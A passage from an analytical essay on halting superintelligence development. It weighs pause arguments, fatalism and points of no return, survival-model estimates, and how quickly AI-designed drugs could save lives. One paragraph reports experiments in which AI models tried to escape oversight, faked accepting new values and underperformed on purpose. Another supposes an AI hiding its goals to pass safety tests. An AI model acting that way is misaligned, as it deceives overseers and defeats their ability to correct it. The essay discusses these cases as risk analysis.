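If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, even an eighty-year halt is better for people now alive than an immediate launch, but if the risk is 10 percent, a five-year halt is already too long. Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence is and how much safer a halt would make it.

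The two sides also disagree about when to stop. Bostrom would pause late, with a finished system to study, while MIRI would stop before anyone builds one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a one-year pause in which the developer puts more of its effort into safety, when full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If everything the developer learns during the pause stays useful, it should pause at once, which cuts the risk by about 60 percentage points.

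A later start is better if, as AI develops, half of the knowledge goes out of date and safety research becomes three times as productive. The best date is then about nine months away, but waiting until then increases the reduction only from 44.8 to 47.9 points. In this model, pausing too early is therefore only slightly less safe than pausing at the best time. Either way, every later improvement in AI reaches people a year late.

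### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several concern lost credibility. If a pause comes too early, people may think it was pointless and refuse another when one is needed. If governments ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, they may ignore the next ones too.

A pause could also move AI development to more dangerous places, such as secret programmes, uncooperative countries or armed forces with a national security exemption. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively once it ended. MIRI's draft addresses this last danger by restricting research and tracking chips, but that requires the kind of strong control apparatus that Bostrom fears could lead to totalitarian rule. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling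 a superintelligence.

Bostrom also worries that a temporary halt could become permanent. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If they are never very old or very ill, they may always prefer to wait a little longer. MIRI's draft may add to this problem, because either the United States or China could veto higher training limits. Bostrom thinks it is less risky for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety work. He also considers a short joint suspension, with inspectors checking that the largest American and Chinese data centres are idle.

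Finally, a pause would leave people exposed for longer to dangers that stronger AI might reduce, including war, and enforcing the pause could itself cause a war. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that governments may have to use military force against a country that keeps building superintelligence. They expect few countries to try building it once leaders understand the danger, but they concede that a reckless state might do so if its leaders believed it offered a 95 percent chance of great wealth and a 5 percent chance of extinction.

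Suppose enforcing a halt carried a 2 percent risk of a war that killed a billion people, or 20 million expected deaths. If the halt reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would prevent about 82 million expected deaths, so it would still be worth the risk. If catastrophe were unavoidable, the halt would risk the war without saving anyone from extinction.

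## What it takes for a catastrophe to be inevitable

Supporters of a halt reject the point-of-no-return reply's assumption that people can no longer avert an AI catastrophe. Ancient philosophers argued about how to act when an outcome seems settled, and one of the mistakes they discussed is still easy to make.

### The Idle Argument

In *On Fate*, the Roman philosopher Cicero describes an argument about a sick man. If the man is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he is fated not to recover, a doctor cannot save him. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Philosophers named this the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero adds that the argument works the same way without fate, if it has always been true that the man will recover.

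Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher who believed in fate, replied that fate settles some outcomes only together with the acts that produce them. If Laius is fated to have a son, it makes no sense to add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must also be fated to have an opponent. Likewise, the sick man may be fated to recover because he is fated to call a doctor. Chrysippus contrasted these cases with simpler ones, such as Socrates being fated to die on a certain day whatever he does.

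An AI catastrophe is more like Milo's match than Socrates' death, because a superintelligence cannot kill anyone unless somebody builds it. So people who say AI will destroy humanity whatever anyone does are predicting other people's choices as well as technology.

A fatalist could answer that people are fated to build a superintelligence. Carneades, a critic of the Stoics, thought Chrysippus had not dealt with this kind of difficulty. He argued that if earlier causes settle everything, then nothing is in our power, but some things clearly are, so fate cannot govern everything. A developer doesn't have to resolve that dispute before deciding whether to build a superintelligence. The catastrophe would result from decisions like this one, so the developer cannot treat it as settled in advance.

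Treating cancer is probably not one of the steps that lead to the catastrophe, so it may well be true that AI will destroy humanity whether or not a hospital uses a cancer drug designed by AI. But it makes no sense to say that this will happen whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, because the catastrophe requires someone to build it, just as Milo needs an opponent to wrestle.

The Idle Argument has another flaw, which Chrysippus's reply does not address. Even if the sick man is certain to die, a doctor might relieve his pain. The point-of-no-return reply is based on this idea.

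### Comparing choices while the outcome stays the same

Decision theorists study a modern argument similar to the Idle Argument. In *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum describes a student who decides not to study for an exam because he reasons that the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. In Titelbaum's figures, studying lowers the student's well-being by 2 units, and passing gives him 23 units more than failing. He should study if it raises his chance of passing by more than about 9 percentage points. His mistake is to treat his chance of passing as the same whether or not he studies.

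The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made the point with nuclear disarmament in *The Logic of Decision*. Suppose a country is deciding whether to have nuclear weapons and knows that its rival will do the same. Titelbaum assigns these values to the four possible results:

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries arm | −100 | 0 |
| Both countries disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is better by 50 units whether there is war or peace. According to a passage quoted in *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post about the book, Jeffrey held that arguing for disarmament on these grounds also requires the premise that war is equally probable whichever choice the country makes. People who believe in deterrence reject that premise. If they think the chance of war is 10 percent with nuclear weapons and 80 percent without them, the expected value is −10 for arming and −30 for disarming.

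Jeffrey also described how a supporter of disarmament could keep the argument, by conceding that deterrence prevents some wars but holding that nuclear weapons cause as many by accident. The probability of war would then be the same with or without the weapons.

The independence condition is Jeffrey's extra premise applied to AI, extended to cover the date and severity of the catastrophe. How closely it must hold depends on the stakes. In the disarmament example, disarming gains 50 units and peace is worth 100 units more than war, so disarming remains the better choice unless it raises the probability of war by more than 50 percentage points. In the earlier example of AI that prevents 10 million deaths a year for five years, the benefit was 125 million life-years and averting the catastrophe was worth 287 billion life-years. An increase of about 0.044 percentage points in the probability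 of catastrophe is enough to reverse that decision. The increase that can be tolerated is therefore about a thousand times smaller for AI than for disarmament.

A correlation between using AI and catastrophe would not by itself violate the condition. Titelbaum describes a person in a bar deciding whether to order a third cocktail. People with addictive personalities are more likely to order one, and they are also more likely to become smokers. If genes have already settled the person's personality, refusing the drink doesn't make smoking less likely. Similarly, countries that adopt AI medicine quickly may also be more likely to build superintelligence, because enthusiasm for technology leads to both. That correlation would count against using the medicine only if using it made superintelligence more likely.

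Decision theorists disagree about whether such signs should affect a choice. Jeffrey's own formula uses the probability of each outcome given the act, so the cocktail would count as bad news and be the wrong choice. Philosophers developed causal decision theory partly in response to such cases, and under it only an act's effects matter. Most people would probably agree with the causal theory about the cocktail.

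### Three meanings of "inevitable"

When people call a catastrophe inevitable, they may be making any of three claims.

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can prevent it. | An asteroid is too close to deflect. |
| I cannot prevent it. | One voter's ballot will not decide an election. |
| It will happen. | A smoker could quit but never will. |

The world is on a doomed trajectory only if nobody can prevent the catastrophe. People often argue for one of the weaker claims and then draw conclusions that follow only from this stronger one.

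A prediction can be correct even though people could have made it false. Cicero gives the example of Philoctetes, a Greek warrior whose companions abandoned him on the island of Lemnos after a snake bit him. Cicero writes that it had always been true that they would leave him there, but before the bite nothing in nature was going to cause it. A doctor may be 99 percent sure that a patient will never stop smoking. It would be strange for the patient to cite this forecast as a reason to buy cigarettes, since the forecast is about whether he will buy them. Governments would make a similar mistake if they refused to negotiate a ban on superintelligence because experts expected them to refuse.

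Being unable to prevent an AI catastrophe is a better reason to ignore it, but only for people who really are unable to. A nurse can ignore it for this reason when deciding whether to give a patient a drug. The presidents of the United States and China cannot jointly use the same reason, because an agreement between them might prevent the catastrophe. The same forecast could therefore justify using AI in a hospital without justifying a national programme to build more powerful AI.

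Suppose five companies can each build a superintelligence that would kill everyone. Each company knows that each of the other four has an independent 90 percent chance of going ahead. If one company refuses, the chance that at least one of the others goes ahead is 99.99 percent. Each company can say almost truthfully that its own choice makes no difference, but if all five refused, there would be no catastrophe.

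"Almost" matters here because the stakes are so high. One company's refusal lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. If averting the catastrophe is worth 287 billion life-years, that reduction is worth about 29 million life-years. Going ahead would do more good only if the company's cures added more than that before the catastrophe. If the other companies were certain to go ahead, refusing would not lower the probability at all.

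It is unrealistic to assume that the companies decide independently, since they watch each other closely. One company's refusal might persuade another to stop, or encourage it to take the lead. If the companies also reason alike, each one's decision is evidence of what the others will decide. That evidence counts in favour of refusing under Jeffrey's formula, but under causal decision theory only a refusal's actual effect on the others counts.

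Small steps can also add up. In a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that gradual risks are hard to regulate because no single year of AI development is clearly dangerous enough to justify a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that this is a political problem, but reply that each year of development also makes later development more likely, because people build AI into more of society. A government that foresees this should count the later danger as part of this year's risk. Otherwise it could decide every year that one more year makes no difference, until it can no longer stop development.

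### Developers who expect AI to arrive anyway

Some leaders of AI companies have said that nobody can stop the technology. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called its progress "inexorable" and wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that humanity was already "past the event horizon", a reference to the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return.

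Both men claim that powerful AI is inevitable, but neither concludes that it will destroy humanity. Amodei's remark about steering implies that it doesn't have to. Someone could accept both men's claims and still think that people can decide whether powerful AI turns out well. The point-of-no-return reply also needs the premise that powerful AI will be lethal however people build it.

Amodei's argument also depends on what rivals would do. It gives a company reason to think it cannot stop AI alone, but it is weaker evidence that governments could not stop AI together. In the 2026 essay, Amodei recommends denying advanced chips to authoritarian countries, which could hold them back for a few years and give democracies time to be more careful. If governments can slow some developers by controlling chips, they might be able to slow all of them.

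Acting alone is still difficult. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues describe AI development as a race that no single player can stop, because a ban would require the whole world to agree even though every country would want the benefits of AI. In a later reply to critics, they add that a European ban would do little if the United States and China kept developing AI. They conclude that a ban would be difficult but still treat it as one of the main ways humanity could survive.

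People should also be cautious about predictions from those who profit when others believe them. A company that expects AI to arrive anyway has an excuse to build it, and a government may not try to stop the company if it believes this prediction. The prediction could still be true, but agreement among AI developers is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people with nothing to gain.

### When the point of no return comes

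Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly.

In the case of the confined superhuman AI, there is too little time to convince rivals of the danger, and only another AI could oppose theirs, but nobody knows how to align one. In another example, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and their abilities are improving much faster than safety research. So many people are making money from AI that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing it down or keeping it out of positions of power. In the last example, AI that is good at little except persuasion has made public debate so hostile and partisan that governments and AI companies can no longer take the danger seriously, or it has damaged the judgement of the people who were trying to reduce the risk.

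In the second and third examples, the world's governments could still physically switch off the dangerous systems, but they fail to do so because of money, ideology or confusion. The people working on AI risk have lost their influence, but a president or a large enough public movement might still have some. The definition therefore concerns only what that one group can do, while a trajectory is doomed only if nobody can prevent the catastrophe.

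The word "significantly" also makes the definition too weak to support the argument about benefits. Someone choosing a career could reasonably ignore a chance to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but in the earlier example that reduction is worth 287 million life-years, more than twice as much as preventing 10 million deaths a year for five years. Humanity could therefore have passed Kokotajlo's point of no return and still have good reason to give up those benefits.

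Readers of Kokotajlo's essay raised a related problem, which is that when it becomes too late to prevent something depends on the means available. One gave the example of catching a falling ball with a net. A net that can stop the ball only at speeds below 19.6 metres per second has to catch it within two seconds of its release, but a net that can stop it at twice that speed allows four seconds. Similarly, a date that is too late for persuading AI companies one by one may not be too late for an international treaty. Kokotajlo replied that the definition was always relative to a group of people and the influence they have now.

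Whether a catastrophe is inevitable also depends on whether people know how to use the means they have. Another reader remarked that in one sense it is never too late, because somebody could always type the program for a safe superintelligence. This possibility is no help in practice, because nobody knows what to type. But researchers could discover a better method of alignment next year, so a point of no return based on what they can do today could turn out to be wrong. Someone who says that the point has passed must therefore predict what people will learn as well as what they will choose.

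### Whether political will can return

Some writers describe a "soft" point of no return, at which people could still switch AI off in theory but governments no longer have the will to do it. One objection is that governments could regain the will. China's leader could decide that superintelligence threatens the country and demand negotiations. If AI caused mass unemployment, voters in a democracy could elect politicians who promised to stop it, although an election might come too late. Some other routes to a ban, such as a military coup, would themselves be disasters.

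The best answer to this objection is that governments might lose the ability to act as well as the will. If they came to depend on AI for their armies, economies and decisions, they might no longer be able to form an independent policy on it. That would be a point of no return, whereas a government that doesn't want to regulate AI this year could still decide to do so later.

The history of automation gives only modest support to the hope that voters will force a ban. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of a country permanently banning automation because of worker unrest, which usually caused only delays. The Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in England, failed. New Jersey is a small exception, where a law inspired by fears of automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Cappelen and colleagues add that unrest in one country does little to change policy in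 another, so unhappy workers in the United States, for example, have little influence on China.

Events in 2026 suggest that political action on AI was still possible. By September, Axios reported, the public was widely debating the risk of extinction. Kokotajlo, who had described how people could lose the ability to act, was among those proposing a verified slowdown that year, which would make little sense if it were already too late. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a national security risk, which showed that a government could act forcefully against a leading developer, although that dispute was not about extinction. These events make it hard to claim that governments have no power left, though they do not make a global agreement likely.

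### Whether anyone could know that the point had passed

According to Cicero, Carneades used to say that even the god Apollo could predict only events whose causes made them necessary. Knowing that a catastrophe is inevitable would require knowing that such causes already exist. People usually have much weaker evidence, such as failed negotiations or slow progress in alignment research.

Suppose treaty talks collapse, and that this is three times as likely if the point of no return has passed as if it has not. Someone who began with even odds should now be 75 percent sure that the point has passed. After three independent signs of the same strength, the person should be about 96 percent sure. How sure the person needs to be depends on what restraint could achieve:

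| If the point has not passed, restraint would | The benefits win if the chance that it has not passed is below | Signs needed, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risk by 1 percentage point | 4.4% | 3 |
| Reduce the risk by 10 points | 0.44% | 5 |
| Prevent the catastrophe entirely | 0.044% | 8 |

These figures again assume benefits of 125 million life-years. Real signs would rarely be independent, because a single cause, such as hostility between the United States and China, could produce several of them. Eight signs might therefore provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

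The most dangerous cases might give no warning. If an AI system hid its real goals and passed every safety test, the point of no return might come when its developers decided to trust it. They would probably conclude from the test results that the danger had fallen. People could also make the opposite mistake of believing it was too late when it wasn't, and recklessly pursue AI's benefits.

A false belief that the point has passed can also come true, if it leads enough people to stop working on alignment or calling for a ban when those efforts could have averted the catastrophe. A person who wrongly believes there is still time will waste effort and may give up cures for nothing, but this mistake cannot make an avoidable catastrophe inevitable.

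### Four ways humanity could survive

The four defences in *AI Survival Stories* offer a way to estimate how near to certain the catastrophe is. Cappelen and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and disaster happens only if a danger passes through all of them. Each defence has a name and a main difficulty:

- **Technical plateau (scientific barriers):** AI has improved quickly, attracts a great deal of money and talent, and could eventually improve itself.
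- **Cultural plateau (a ban):** the whole world would have to agree.
- **Alignment (AI with harmless goals):** the goals of powerful AI may conflict with human ones, because both sides need resources and people plan to control it.
- **Oversight (catching and disabling dangerous systems):** as AI becomes more powerful, this would have to become almost perfectly reliable.

The authors count extinction, near-extinction, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. They do not count a world governed by AI as a failure if people remain free to run their own lives.

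The paper includes these sample estimates of the chance that each defence works if the earlier ones have failed. The last column is the product of the four chances of failure:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
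| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Differences in how likely people think each defence is to work multiply into much larger differences in their estimates of doom. The pessimist gives each defence a 10 percent chance. An optimist who gives each a 90 percent chance is nine times as hopeful about each one, but the pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the optimist's. (The paper mistakenly applies that figure to the chance of survival.) The paper argues that such strong optimism is unjustified. If there is even a 20 percent chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive, keeping the risk of doom below 5 percent requires at least a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight will work.

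Certainty of catastrophe is also difficult to reach in this model. Someone who gave each defence only a 1 percent chance of working would still put the chance of survival at 4 percent. To get that below 0.04 percent, they would have to give each defence a chance of about 1 in 10,000.

Nobody can make science harder, so if a technical plateau saved humanity, it would be by luck. The argument therefore depends mainly on how much people can improve the other three defences.

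For the alignment fan, raising the chance of a ban from 20 to 40 percent would cut the probability of doom from 21.6 to 16.2 percent. That is more than a hundred times the reduction needed to outweigh the benefits in the earlier example. For someone who gives every defence a 1 percent chance, raising the chance of a ban by one percentage point lowers the probability of doom by nearly one point. For the strong optimist, raising the chance of a ban from 90 to 91 percent lowers it by only 0.001 points, too little to justify giving up those benefits. In this model, pessimism about alignment makes a ban more valuable, as long as a ban is possible.

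### Objections to the four stories

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung objects that the four stories may leave out other ways to survive. For example, there might be many superhuman AI systems with different goals, none strong enough to defeat the rest. People would not control these systems or share their goals, but each system might stop the others from taking over. Dung compares this to the fact that no human has ever been able to destroy humanity alone.

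Dung argues that adding an "everything else" category would not solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of possibilities they have not thought of. The method therefore gives an upper limit on the probability of doom. The traditional method, which adds up the ways AI could destroy humanity, gives a lower limit because it may leave some out. Dung recommends using both. If the lower limit were higher than the upper one, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

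Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper limit, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons he might stay away, such as illness or a better party. The list may be incomplete, but it would be surprising if it left out the real reason. The comparison gives only limited reassurance, because we know from experience why people miss parties but have no experience of living alongside superintelligence. If rival AI systems had an even chance of protecting humanity once everything else had failed, the moderate optimist's probability of doom would halve to about 3 percent.

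The three philosophers also doubt that several superintelligences would be safer than one. The AI systems might fight instead of bargaining, and it might be easy for hostile systems to destroy people even if others were friendly. Safety measures could make the friendly systems less capable than the hostile ones.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc also objects that a conflict of goals need not end in destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and pursue power, yet they do not usually try to exterminate each other. Svarc accepts that AI systems may find power useful for almost any goal, but argues that this doesn't show how much power they would want or what they would sacrifice to get it. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but more power is not always better for him.

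In reply, Cappelen and colleagues argue that countries restrain each other through the threat of retaliation, which may not work against an AI far more powerful than humanity. They also cite experiments in which AI models tried to escape oversight, pretended to have accepted new values, or performed badly on purpose to avoid scrutiny. These results show that alignment is unsolved, but it may still be solvable, and they say themselves that their challenges do not prove alignment will fail. Their objections are therefore evidence of a substantial risk of catastrophe, but only weak evidence that catastrophe is inevitable.

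In *What are the odds?* (2025), the philosopher Marco Grossi argues that the method could make the risk look too small because, for someone with no reason to favour any outcome, the way the defences are connected makes doom more probable than it first seems. One possible illustration starts from the model's five outcomes, in which either one of the four defences saves humanity or none does. Treating all five as equally likely gives a 20 percent probability of doom, while treating every defence as a coin toss gives 6.25 percent. Both look like reasonable ways to represent complete ignorance, so neither figure deserves much confidence.

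Defences can also fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that countries will cooperate on AI, and that each of four defences has an 80 percent chance of working if they cooperate but a 20 percent chance if they race. Each defence then works half the time on average, but the probability of doom is about 21 percent, rather than the 6.25 percent it would be if the defences failed independently. It is 41 percent if countries race and 0.16 percent if they cooperate. The formula allows for this because it uses the probability that each defence fails given that the others already have, but people who fill in the numbers may forget to adjust for it.

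The model's starting point may also affect how people read its results. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, explains that in most debates about AI, people assume humanity will survive and ask what could go wrong. Cappelen and colleagues instead assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what could prevent it. This assumption is useful for finding possible defences, but it is not evidence that AI will destroy humanity. Dung thinks neither side should treat its own view as true until proven otherwise.

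### How sure the experts are

Published estimates of the risk range from almost zero to almost 100 percent. Cappelen and colleagues support their own figures with *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly terrible outcome at about 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on how the question was worded, put it at 10 percent or more. AI has advanced a great deal in the three years since. More recently, the philosopher Will MacAskill called the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and suggested a range of about 1 to 40 percent.

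Yampolskiy's figure of at least 99 percent is far above these estimates, but it still allows up to a 1 percent chance of survival. That is about 23 times the change that would outweigh the benefits in the earlier example. Whether people should give up those benefits depends on how much doing so could raise or lower the chance of survival.

Disagreement among experts is a reason to avoid certainty. Suppose someone's reasoning implies that doom is certain, but they admit a 5 percent chance that they have made a mistake. If the risk would be 20 percent in that case, their overall probability of doom should be 96 percent. To be more than 99.96 percent sure, they would have to put the chance of a mistake below 1 in 2,000. Few people have reason to be that confident in a forecast about a technology nobody has yet built, especially when many experts who have studied the question disagree with them.

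## How much disease and war AI could prevent in the time left

If catastrophe were certain, AI could still do much good beforehand, but only if its benefits arrived in time. In the earlier example, AI prevented deaths at a rate of 10 million a year from the first day. That is roughly the number of people who die of cancer each year, and about one in six of all deaths, based on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day.

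If the catastrophe is five years away, starting three years late would cut the gain from 125 million life-years to 20 million. If it is fifteen years away, the same delay would cut the gain from 1,125 million to 720 million.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. That period would begin only once AI was smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. If catastrophe cannot be avoided, AI that capable might also be close to causing it.

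### How long a new drug takes to reach patients

AI has shortened the early steps of developing rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease gradually scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a protein that helps cause the scarring and to design a molecule that blocks it. Getting from the protein to a molecule worth developing took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the usual time as three to five years, so AI may have saved one and a half to three and a half years.

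After that, development continued at a more ordinary pace. The company gave the drug to healthy volunteers to test its safety, and then to patients in a trial at 21 sites in China. *Preliminary phase 2a readout for a novel drug* dates that trial from April 2023 to August 2024. Each patient took the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks, so recruitment probably took most of the 16 months.

The results were encouraging. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo. A change of about 80 millilitres is large enough to matter to patients. But the trial had only 71 patients, and *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that they were split equally among three doses and a placebo. Only about 18 people took the highest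 dose, so chance could account for part of the difference.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of the final trial in July 2026, almost two years after the previous one ended. Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) reports that the trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. If recruitment takes a year, the last patient will finish in mid-2028, and the drug is very unlikely to reach the market before 2029. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that the company can find a candidate molecule in 9 to 18 months but then moves no faster than the rest of the industry.

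Other drugs go through the same steps. The table's figures for the three phases of human trials come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) cites.

| Step | Typical time | Drugs that go on to the next step | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a molecule | 3 to 5 years | | Much of it |
| Safety tests in the laboratory and in animals | A year or more | | Some of it, by predicting which molecules are toxic |
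| Phase 1: safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% | Little |
| Phase 2: first signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Recruitment and analysis |
| Phase 3: comparison with a placebo or another treatment, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | Recruitment and analysis |
| Review by the FDA | 6 to 10 months, plus about 2 months of initial checks | | Paperwork |
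| Manufacture and worldwide supply | Months in rich countries, often years elsewhere | | Planning |

On these figures, 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. AI could improve that rate by choosing better drugs to test. If it doubled the share that pass Phase 2, twice as many drugs would eventually reach patients, but none would arrive sooner.

Suppose AI finds a molecule in nine months. Safety tests take another year, Phase 1 six months, Phase 2 a year, Phase 3 two years and the FDA's review eight months. The drug then reaches the market after about six years, compared with eight to ten if the search takes the usual three to five years. If the catastrophe is five years away, a drug that researchers start looking for today will arrive too late, and almost all the benefit from new drugs would have to come from those already in trials.

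Getting a vaccine or treatment to the people who need it is the last step, and it can take the longest. Britain began vaccinating people against COVID-19 in December 2020, but a year later fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although drugs that cure it have existed for decades. AI could help plan production and deliveries, but someone would still have to agree to pay for them.

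Drug developers disagree about how much a faster search for molecules is worth. Santoro (2026) argues that AI has transformed this search, but that it was never the most expensive stage of drug development or the one that failed most often. Timmerman Report points out that databases already list more than a million molecules that bind to some target in the body, while only a few thousand drugs are on the market. But *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) puts the full development time at up to 15 years, so saving three years would still be a real gain if the catastrophe were far enough away.

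### The most advanced AI drugs in late 2026

As of October 2026, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full FDA approval. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, which causes scaly patches on the skin. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA should decide on it by mid-March 2027.

The evidence for zasocitinib is strong. Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026) describes two Phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 participants. About 70 percent of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12 percent on a placebo and 31 percent on apremilast, an older pill. In another trial, 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14 percent on its closest rival.

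Zasocitinib is weaker evidence that AI will save lives. Psoriasis rarely kills people directly, so the drug would mainly improve patients' quality of life. Its link to AI is also disputable, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. AIAIAI.FYI notes that there is no agreed standard for how much AI must contribute before a drug counts as "AI-discovered".

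A treatment for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is more likely to prevent deaths. Moderna and Merck make a separate version for each patient, with genetic instructions that train the immune system to recognise up to 34 features of that patient's tumour. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that the companies use AI to choose these features.

*Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) describes a Phase 3 trial with 1,137 patients who had had their tumours surgically removed. All of them took an existing cancer drug, and two thirds also received the vaccine. After two years, 82.2 percent of those who received the vaccine were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70 percent of the others. The vaccine therefore prevented about one recurrence or death for every eight patients who received it.

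The melanoma trial also shows why it takes so long to prove that a treatment works. The two groups did equally well for the first six months, so a six-month trial would have missed the benefit. Even after a median follow-up of about two years, the researchers could not yet say whether the treatment helped patients live longer. Even if it prevented every melanoma death in the world, it would save roughly 60,000 people a year, less than 1 percent of the 10 million in the earlier example.

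Other AI drugs have failed. Bilodeau cites one for the nerve disease ALS, which its developer, Verge Genomics, gave up on after an early trial. Bilodeau adds that AI drugs have passed Phase 1 more often than conventional ones but may lose this advantage in later trials. This would make sense if AI were better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will cure a disease.

A 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called the clinical effect of AI "disappointingly limited". According to Primack and Rychlewski, the paper found that AI drugs, like other drugs, run into difficulty in Phase 2, when researchers must show that they work in large and varied groups of patients. Much of the data about human cells is too sparse or messy for AI to learn from. More powerful AI might make better use of bad data, but somebody would still have to run many of the missing experiments.

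The drugs now in late trials will therefore prevent far fewer than 10 million deaths a year. Someone who expects a catastrophe within five years cannot use the 10 million figure to forecast how many deaths AI drugs will prevent before then.

### Whether more powerful AI would cut death rates quickly

Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly. New treatments must go through long trials, and then need more time to reach enough people to affect the world's death rate. He thinks a sudden change in death rates around that time would more likely be an increase, because the same AI could help people make biological weapons or start a major war.

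His doubt matters more to people who expect catastrophe than to him. Medicine has centuries to catch up if superintelligence turns out well, but if it kills everyone soon after it arrives, AI will have helped patients only through the treatments that weaker systems delivered first.

The best evidence against Bostrom's view comes from COVID-19 vaccines. The first human trial in the United States began in March 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented about 14 million COVID-19 deaths in the following year, or nearly 20 million including deaths that governments had failed to record as COVID-19. So medicine can save more than 10 million people a year within two years of discovering a new disease.

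Amodei argues that many more treatments could move at this speed. Trials are often slow because most drugs have small effects, which are hard to distinguish from chance. In a standard trial, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. If AI designed drugs with very large effects, trials could be small and regulators could decide quickly.

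AI might also remove other obstacles. Millions of AI researchers could work on different diseases at once, find ways to predict a drug's effects without human trials, and direct factories and deliveries hour by hour. Regulators might relax their rules if they believed the world would end in five years, since side effects that appear after ten years would no longer matter.

These arguments apply better to some diseases than to others. COVID-19 was spreading so fast that the Pfizer vaccine trial, with about 43,000 volunteers, recorded 170 cases within months, nearly all in the placebo group. Diseases like Alzheimer's develop over many years, and a treatment for ageing would have to keep people healthy for years before anyone could be sure it worked. AI that predicted trial results would help only if people trusted it, and the obvious way to earn that trust is to compare its predictions with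 the results of many real trials.

AI has already helped one treatment reach patients within months, which was possible because the drug already existed. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used an AI system to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill. The FDA authorised it for emergency use that November. In RECOVERY, a later British trial with 8,156 hospital patients, 12 percent of those who took baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14 percent of those who did not.

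Researchers already knew how to make baricitinib and what side effects to expect, so they could skip most of the early steps. Bostrom's doubt is therefore reasonable for new drugs, but less so for new uses of old ones. If only a few years are left, looking for new uses for medicines that pharmacies already stock may save more people than inventing new medicines.

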